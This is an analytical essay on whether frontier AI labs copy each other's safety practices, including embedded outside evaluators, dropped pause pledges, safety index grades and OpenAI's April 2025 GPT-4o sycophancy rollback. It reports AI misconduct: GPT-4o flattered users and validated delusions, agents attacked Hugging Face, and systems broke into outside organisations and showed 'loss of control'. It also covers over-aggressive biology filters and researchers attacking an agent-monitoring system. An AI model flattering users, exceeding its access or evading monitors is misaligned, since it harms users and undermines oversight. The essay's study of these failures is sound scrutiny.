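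All three policies only "express intentions to explore" oversight by third parties or boards, in METR's words, so outsiders had no way to establish whether a company was keeping its rules. Each company could also revise its own policy as its understanding improved. On these points, the other two companies can hardly have weakened Anthropic's example, because Anthropic's own commitment was no firmer.

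Rivals have not copied some of Anthropic's costliest practices. Amodei listed the company's sacrifices as proof of good faith, but two of them count against his theory. He wrote that Anthropic was, as far as he knew, the first and "still only" frontier company to refuse AI services to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries. Anthropic announced that rule in September 2025, so rivals had had about a year to copy it. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic's filters against biological misuse block a good deal of legitimate biology, and that competitors sometimes "sell against us" by advertising models that permit more.

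Customers will reward a safety practice when it protects them, but in the second case they have a reason to reward the company that does less. An overcautious filter hinders the biologists who pay for Claude, while the benefit goes to everyone who is spared an attack.

### Can standards spread downwards?

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks in the world had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

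Such a clause gives the least careful serious competitor some influence over everyone else's standards. This is the same pressure Amodei relies on, since a lab that watches its rivals for practices worth matching will also notice when they save money by dropping one.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar provisions before OpenAI did. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. All three labs that wrote the first frameworks added some version of this exception within about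 six months of one another.

If similar documents published a few months apart are evidence of a race to the top, then this is evidence of a race to the bottom, again led by Anthropic. The three companies may also have independently reached the same conclusion, that once a rival has exposed the world to a danger, a lab that holds back removes little of that danger and may lose its position. A conditional promise that a company will keep is also worth more than an absolute one that it will break, and Amodei makes roughly this argument in defending Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its unilateral pause commitment.

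Because OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes under its clause, outsiders should at least be able to test the clause by counting the adjustments and asking which rival provoked each one.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

The quickest apparent case of copying came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators (outside researchers who work inside a lab and see much of what its staff see). Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day and spoke of "employee-like access".

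Before September, labs already gave outsiders some access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described the company's use of third-party testers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), published in August, reports that Google DeepMind had also taken part in a pilot designed so that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The promise made in September was new because it offered access close to an employee's, over a long period.

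#### What Anthropic did

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

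Anthropic announced the stronger arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. It could not veto METR's findings, but it could require narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public.

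Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but according to the report's opening, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one, and readers can't tell how much each contributed to the redactions.

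#### What OpenAI did

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research would look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR would study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce would examine the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, would mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training.

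| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced 15 October | Announced 16 November; Transluce starts in early December |
| Size and length | Six people | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams, with some exclusions | Selected models, data and documents, agreed separately with each assessor |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, and assessors can explain how these affect their conclusions. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

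This access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, describes it in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It is taking no payment from OpenAI, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive its complete findings.

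Critics focused on whom the assessors can talk to. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

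The restriction on conversations matters more because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, later recalled watching evaluators negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why anyone was negotiating, since Altman had already promised it publicly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a review by thezvi that includes Balesni's account, welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but finds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

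OpenAI can fairly say that it has made a lot of progress in a short time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that when METR and a second nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer, their three researchers had six days on site in total. Four months for a team of six is much more. Anthropic also gives its highest level of access only to METR. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In that respect, its terms are stricter than Transluce's. Reuters had reported in October that both companies were seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish.

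#### Why OpenAI followed

OpenAI had strong reasons to invite outside evaluators and might have done so whatever Anthropic did. Its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the week of the November announcement, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control".

In the White House Accord of 29 September, six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Altman had made his promise 17 days earlier, so the accord cannot have caused it. But the November announcement presented the assessments as support for OpenAI's commitments under the accord, and thezvi noticed that it left out Altman's pledge. OpenAI thus matched Anthropic in what it promised but delivered something closer to the accord's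 weaker standard.

The accord is the main commitment for the other signatories, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia. On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor is a weaker check than a team that can see what employees see. Still, an idea that Amodei had pushed reached all six companies in some form within three months, whereas frameworks took 17 months to reach Meta. This supports his version of the theory, in which governments are one of the channels.

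There is some evidence that the practice helps make models safer. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. But rivals could copy the practice perfectly and still miss the most important failures. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR how hard it is to make sure that test results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" in which researchers test a model.

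### Did it help to be ahead?

Comparing frameworks with embedded evaluators gives a rough test of Amodei's claim about the frontier. In 2023 Anthropic had raised about an eighth as much money as OpenAI and was clearly not the market leader. By 2026 it was at the front, and in his reply to Calvin, Amodei refers to a "several-month model lead" that Anthropic partly gave up by holding back Mythos.

In 2023 OpenAI took about five weeks to announce that it was drafting a policy like Anthropic's and 90 days to publish one. In 2026 it made its promise within hours and announced signed agreements after 65 days. Both delays were shorter in 2026, as Amodei would predict, but the delay before a published policy or signed agreement shrank by a much smaller proportion. The 2023 policy was also closer to Anthropic's terms than the 2026 agreements were.

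Two cases are weak evidence, particularly since the second followed an alarming accident at the company doing the copying. The practices that nobody copied also count against the claim. Anthropic kept its sales ban on Chinese-controlled companies and its strict biological filters while it was in the lead, but competitors did not accept the same losses. The evidence so far fits a narrower theory, in which a leader can get rivals to make promises quickly but has much less effect on what they are willing to give up.

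A good test would be whether rivals copy the next burdensome safety practice that Anthropic adopts while it is ahead, if no law, agreement or accident also pushes them to adopt it. These conditions were rare in 2026.

### Pressure to be safer is not a minimum standard

Competitive pressure can make many companies safer, but even a race to the top that worked well could not ensure that every company capable of causing a catastrophe is safe enough. The risk of catastrophe depends most on the least careful developer, which is likely to be the one that cares least about what recruits and journalists think.

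Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, took 17 months to publish a safety framework. Throughout that time it released powerful models, including some whose weights anyone could download and which it could not recall. Such a delay would be unremarkable for most industry standards, but it is long when developers release a new generation of models every few months.

Competition works best at correcting faults that customers can see. When users complained in April 2025 that ChatGPT had started to flatter them, Altman promised the first fixes the same day. Users can't see when a safeguard against biological weapons is missing, and few would cancel a subscription over it.

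Amodei doesn't claim that the race to the top is enough. In a June 2026 essay, he argued that transparency laws such as SB 53 were no longer enough either, and called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he thinks a government agency should be able to block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as American aviation authorities inspect aircraft before they fly. He has since told Calvin that Anthropic's critics attacked the company intensely for this position.

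That answers the objection but somewhat weakens the original argument. If the law has to deal with companies that don't respond to competition, then much of a careful leader's value is in helping to get the law passed, by showing that a practice is feasible and arguing for it. Illinois has already passed such a law. From 1 January 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, MINT Research reports. The requirement will apply even to developers that have never lost a recruit to Anthropic, and it will take effect more than four years after Anthropic published its first framework.

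## Do the labs that call themselves careful act differently when it costs them?

A company can only set an example worth copying if it is careful itself. Anthropic's case for being at the frontier assumes that it behaves differently from whichever company would otherwise take its place. If that is true, Anthropic should make sacrifices for safety that its rivals don't, and it should keep its commitments even when they put it at a disadvantage. Outsiders should also be able to measure the difference.

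Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which want a supplier they can trust, so some extra caution helps it commercially. The most telling evidence is a decision that puts a lab at a disadvantage and brings it no obvious benefit, especially when a rival in a similar position chose differently.

### The sacrifices Amodei lists

Amodei defended Anthropic's record in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin. He listed things the company had done over the previous year that he said were good for safety and "very costly to us commercially", and wrote that they far outweighed Calvin's complaints. Zvi Mowshowitz published the full reply on his blog, thezvi. Four of the items Amodei listed are concrete enough to compare with what others have reported.

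#### Holding back Mythos

Amodei writes that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only selected partners had access, so that they could secure their own software. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report, confirms that Anthropic released Mythos to a handful of trusted organisations in early April. The February date comes from Amodei himself. Labs normally spend some weeks testing a finished model, so caution probably delayed the general release by two to four months.

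OpenAI also staged a release that summer, giving GPT-5.6 first to "trusted partners" and then to the public on 9 July, but *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had asked it to. Anthropic restricted Mythos voluntarily, about two months before the government first intervened. That intervention, on 12 June, blocked the company from offering the model to foreigners for 18 days. According to Amodei, Anthropic was several months ahead when it restricted Mythos, so OpenAI may never have faced the same choice.

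The delay cost Anthropic sales, and Amodei thinks it used up much of the company's lead, but Anthropic could still use the model itself. METR's November report on Anthropic's research, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5. These figures deserve little trust because they are self-reported, partly in informal Slack polls. But a model that customers can't buy can clearly still help to build the next one, so holding back a release protects the public from misuse by customers without necessarily slowing the company down.

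The delay didn't deter investors either. In late May, while Mythos was still restricted, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $900 billion valuation and overtook OpenAI for the first time, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

#### Biology filters

Anthropic first applied its stricter protections against biological weapons in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that evaluators had found the model might help novices build such weapons. OpenAI began applying comparable protections that July, so the two companies differ mainly in how much legitimate work they will block. Amodei says Anthropic wants "zero tolerance" for this threat and has spent months trying to make its filters refuse fewer harmless requests. thezvi, an outsider, calls the filtering "crazy aggressive".

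Self-interest partly explains this, because an attack traced to Claude could destroy the company. It doesn't explain why Anthropic blocks more than competitors who face the same risk. Amodei gives no figure for the lost business, but the customers Anthropic is losing are biologists, whom he says it particularly wants to serve. Of the four decisions, this one gives a company the least in return.

#### The dispute with the Defense Department

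Anthropic's clash with the US defence department in February 2026 could have cost it the most. The two had a two-year, $200 million agreement, which Amodei's statement on American AI leadership had cited in October 2025 as evidence of good relations with the Trump administration. The department then demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude, and the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

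On 26 March, federal judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, in an opinion that *AI #162: Visions of Mythos* calls "scathing". Public sympathy had also helped, and Claude had risen to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on either outcome when it refused. Amodei writes that its stand "could have seriously damaged the company's future", which seems right.

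The two limits still allowed a great deal of military work. NDTV notes media reports that the US government used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. According to *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), the Washington Post was the first to report a link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that even such a use would not have violated Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. The company kept to its stated limits under heavy pressure, but that won't do much to reassure people who think those limits are too loose.

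#### Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic's refusal to serve companies under Chinese control is harder to verify, because outsiders can read its terms of service but not its customer list. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* reported the refusal in October 2025 as Amodei's own claim. Amodei estimates the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. OpenAI had blocked access from inside China in 2024, so the remaining difference between the two companies is how they treat Chinese-owned businesses elsewhere.

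The rule also suits the US government, which Anthropic needs as a customer and regulator, and it matches Amodei's long-standing view that democracies should lead in AI. It may well be sincere and expensive, but it is better evidence of Anthropic's view of China than of how carefully the company treats its own models.

#### Political costs

In Amodei's other examples, the company mostly lost political goodwill. When Anthropic backed California's SB 53 in 2025, it was the only major AI company to do so openly, The Decoder reported, and President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused it of "regulatory capture". By May 2026 such support was much less of a sacrifice. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the stricter Illinois bill on audits, and Transformer inferred that neither expected compliance to be onerous. Amodei also says that Anthropic's support for export controls on chips has caused trouble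 with industry partners it is "very dependent" on. thezvi says that OpenAI was dropping its support for the controls at about this time.

### Calvin's nine complaints

Calvin's list is about the same company in the same year. Amodei answered it in three ways.

| Amodei's answer | What Calvin had listed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business that predates his September call to slow down | An in-house team designing chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending of computing power on faster AI research |
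| Changes that gave the company necessary flexibility | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which dropped the unilateral commitment to slow or stop; a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on models used inside the company |
| Things Anthropic could have handled better | A letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins at outside organisations on misconfiguration, which Anthropic later walked back; the remark about safety from second place; a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law |

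The business items don't help distinguish between the explanations, because a company would buy chips and computing power whether it wanted profit or believed it must stay at the frontier to make others safer. Amodei's point about timing is fair for contracts Anthropic signed before September, but it can't explain what came afterwards. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one of its unreleased internal models in September or October, at about the time Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

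The mistakes Amodei concedes are all things Anthropic said or proposed to the public or to Congress. This matters because the case for having a careful company build frontier AI depends heavily on that company's own account of its models. In the letter, Anthropic gave Congress the explanation most convenient to itself, and corrected it later. thezvi reads Amodei as taking responsibility while arguing that the right number of errors isn't zero. That standard is reasonable for a busy company, but it is harder to accept when all the errors favour the company.

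Commitments that Anthropic wrote down years earlier are a better test than the two lists, because nobody could pick those commitments to suit the outcome. Each man chose his own examples, so comparing the lengths of the lists wouldn't settle much.

### The pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. This exit condition had an obvious weakness because Anthropic itself decided whether it had been met. Still, the promise committed the company to an action that would have hurt it.

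Anthropic had to meet a smaller promise in the same document first. It sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete found in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and pointed to a revision of October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. But in 2023 it had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to a threshold, and the current policy did not set these out. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF, but its main version history did not mention it explicitly.

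Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Controlplane Labs' *Safety commitments national security*, the company will now delay development only if its leaders believe both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In the same week that it gave up this limit on its own development, Anthropic was refusing to give in to the Defense Department and kept a limit on what customers may do with its models.

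#### Anthropic's grounds

Anthropic's main stated reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the same argument used to justify careful labs building frontier AI, now applied against pausing. It may be correct, but Anthropic also had strong competitors in 2023, when it was behind them and dangerous capabilities seemed some way off, so it knew about this objection when it made the promise.

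*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person defence on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the revision mainly to "learning from design flaws". It denies that the change was a response to high risk from current models or to a sudden realisation that regulation was unlikely. The author always regarded the first policy as a version to improve on, and would have pushed for a far less ambitious design if they had expected people to treat it as "binding oneself to the mast".

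Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's revision broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. It is good for a company to correct its mistakes, and critics who call every revision a betrayal discourage companies from promising anything. But if Anthropic thought of the pledge as a draft, it needed to make that much clearer to the people relying on it.

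Chris Painter, who works on policy at METR and saw a draft of the new version, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that, without sharp thresholds, the danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

#### What version 3.0 still asks of the company

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps some useful obligations. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a roadmap of safety work. Big advances in capability need approval from the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Zvi objects that a leading company that describes the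 measures needed for safety should take them itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, he writes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent."

A first test of the new version came within nine months. The policy names a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, after METR's November report, that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

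Under the 2023 rules, outsiders could at least have asked whether Anthropic had paused, but under version 3.0 they have to judge whether the company's explanation is good.

### OpenAI's promises of 2023

OpenAI has also described itself as careful. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it wrote that it had tried to set up its structure "in a way that aligns our incentives with a good outcome", and gave three examples: the Charter's clause on assisting other projects, a cap on shareholders' returns, and control by a nonprofit.

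#### Assisting a rival

OpenAI has never announced that any project came close enough to AGI to trigger the Charter's clause. Applying the clause now would be awkward because the obvious candidate is Anthropic. Sources told Axios that many people in the industry think Anthropic is the company closest to superintelligence (reprinted in Ya Libnan as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). OpenAI could reply that nobody has shown Anthropic to have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, or that it doesn't consider Anthropic's values close enough to its own. The Charter names no judge, so OpenAI could give either reply and keep competing without formally breaking its word.

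#### Capped returns and nonprofit control

In 2023 OpenAI said it capped investors' returns because unlimited returns could tempt it to chase ever more profit and to release a system that might cause a catastrophe. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and gave investors ordinary shares without a cap. By OpenAI's own reasoning, this strengthened a dangerous incentive. The change came when AI companies needed far more capital than in 2023 and investors were reluctant to provide it on the old terms.

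Nonprofit control of OpenAI partly survived its reorganisation, which is the company's best answer to the charge that it simply abandoned its structure. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It still appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI also accepted conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware that require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. State officials can enforce those conditions, unlike a statement in an essay.

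These powers matter only if the foundation uses them. Under the 2023 arrangement, the nonprofit's board had full legal authority over the company. It dismissed Altman in November of that year, but employees and investors revolted, and he was back within five days.

Anthropic never promised to cap its investors' returns. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies he wants humans to surrender free will*. OpenAI's 2023 argument about unlimited returns also applies to Anthropic, although thezvi mentions that Anthropic had recently committed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

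### What outside graders found

The best-known attempt to compare the companies is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the March 2023 pause letter. For the July 2026 edition, which the institute still listed as current in December, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public information and whatever the companies chose to provide.

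Anthropic came first in the institute's ranking with a C+, and no company received an A in any area, NDTV reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta came next, followed by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and Z.ai, and Mistral came last. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are Chinese.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | Place in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 1st (C+) |
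| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | 2nd or 3rd |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | 2nd or 3rd |
| Meta | F | D | D | 4th |
| xAI | D− | D | D | 7th |

Anthropic has led every edition, and in July 2026 it was ahead in five of the six areas, as Krishan notes. This supports the claim that outsiders can measure a difference. But Anthropic's lead over its closest rival is small, and by December 2025 OpenAI had the same letter grade. The gap between the top three companies and the rest was larger.

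Existential safety matters most for the argument, since a careful builder at the front is supposed to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The panel failed all nine companies in this area and called efforts across the industry "entirely inadequate". Being the best of the nine still has some value if one of them is going to build the technology anyway, but even the best is far from safe enough.

The index rewards companies for publishing documents and answering questions, so a careful but secretive firm would score badly. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did not respond to the survey. Mistral says the framework doesn't suit companies that release open models. The grades also depend on experts' judgement, and the indicators have changed between editions, so a rise from D+ to C may partly reflect changes in how companies were assessed.

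The grades are also coarse. Anthropic had a C+ both before and after it dropped its pledge to pause. The evaluators still found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were all "moving the goalposts" on earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Anthropic's inclusion counts against the prediction that the careful company's commitments hold better than its rivals'.

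### How much commercial position explains

Some of Anthropic's conduct goes beyond what its commercial position would predict. Its refusal in February put much more at risk than the contract was worth, and OpenAI signed under the same pressure. Its biology filters lose it customers to companies that could add similar filters but don't. The company also took a smaller risk by backing SB 53 when no other major lab would. A purely commercial company might have done one of these things by misjudging its interests, but is less likely to have done all three.

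These cases are also relevant to the charge that safety talk is a sales tactic. Reed Albergotti, a technology editor at Semafor, considered Sacks's version of that charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) and concluded that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He is probably right, but sincere people who run a company under competitive pressure may still act as anyone else in their position would.

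Anthropic has given up revenue, political favour and some of its lead in released models for the sake of caution, but it seems not to have chosen caution where that would have threatened its place at the frontier. Apart from short training pauses after the accidents of summer 2026, it has not given up the computing power or AI-assisted research that keep it in front, and it withdrew the one promise that could have forced it to. Amodei's theory predicts this, because he thinks Anthropic has far more influence on the industry from the front, but commercial interest predicts it equally well. So we can't tell from Anthropic's record on the decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk whether it is a careful company or an ordinary ambitious one.

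A careful lab may also do harm that comparing its conduct with its rivals' would not reveal. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but thinks this makes the company's position worse, because "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". If he is right, a careful company at the frontier can be safer than its rivals and still make the whole field less cautious. Rob Miles, debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

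The stock-market listing adds a new pressure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* calls the debut record-setting, but Ya Libnan reports that the shares dipped below their listing-day price within a week. On 25 November, Amodei accused rival executives of what *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) calls "vibes-based" positioning. He complained that they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products.

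In the same post he wrote that "we may want limits" on AI systems that build their own successors, and that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build frontier models fully autonomously. He didn't say where those limits should be. Anthropic had told investors in its filing for the listing that each new Claude "directly accelerates development of the next".

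## Has releasing models step by step let society learn in time?

Even a careful developer can't foresee everything its models will do. If iterative deployment works, users of the leading company's early, weaker models will find what it missed, so it matters less whether that company is unusually careful.

OpenAI made a version of this argument before ChatGPT existed. It began letting outside developers build on its models in June 2020, and about two years later it wrote that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone". One lesson was that people often misused the models in ways other than those the company had feared most.

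### Five predictions

OpenAI's February 2023 essay doesn't list any predictions, but its argument for gradual release works only if roughly five things happen.

| Prediction | Basis in the 2023 essay | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Faults show up in weaker released models before stronger ones | Deploying "less powerful versions" avoids having only one shot | A serious fault that first appears in a very capable model |
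| Developers fix faults before they do large harm | People learn "while the stakes are relatively low" | Widespread or irreversible harm before the fix |
| The public sees roughly what the developer has | People "personally experience" the systems | A long or growing gap between internal and public models |
| Institutions use the time to adapt | A gradual transition lets governments put rules in place | Rules and defences that arrive after the models have moved on |
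| The company changes its plans if the risks of release grow | OpenAI said it would do so | Releases that carry on as before after the company itself reports greater danger |

The argument for releasing models step by step depends on the public seeing roughly what OpenAI's own staff see, because people can't adapt to systems that nobody outside the company has used. OpenAI never promised that the public would see this much.

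Learning from step-by-step releases also requires AI to improve in fairly small steps. In its 2025 restatement, OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT "a Rorschach test", because people who expected sudden jumps in AI thought it was bad for safety and people who expected steady progress thought it was a chance to learn. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, as saying that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last, and that he wasn't convinced OpenAI's releases would fit that pattern.

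Commercial interest predicts much of the same behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that learning from products suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. A company that only wanted revenue would also release models early and often, and fix faults that annoyed its customers. But it would be much less willing to hold back a finished model, so the prediction about changing plans best distinguishes the two explanations.

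### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and completed the rollout the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

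OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the causes. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early view was that this and several other changes, which had each looked good alone, together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

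OpenAI's checks before launch then missed the problem:

- Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI's own published rules for its models discouraged it.
- It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good numbers, and went with the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call".

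OpenAI fixed the problem less than a week after the release. It also promised changes to its process, including tests for sycophancy before each launch and a rule that deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. This is close to the "tight feedback loop" that Altman described in 2023.

But user feedback had helped cause the fault, and the users in the trial had approved of it. Testers inside the company were the ones who sensed the problem early, so one of OpenAI's main lessons from this release was to listen more to the people who try models before release.

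### When harm comes first

The update reached a very large audience before OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas". OpenAI listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns. Neither of its two accounts estimates how many people acted on such replies. Restoring the old model prevented more of this bad advice but didn't help anyone who had already followed it.

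Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute had told Nolan about this problem seven weeks earlier, saying that gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful behaviour before the developer had fully dealt with it. OpenAI could fairly reply that some facts emerge only through use. It said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. No laboratory test of the model would have revealed this change in users' behaviour.

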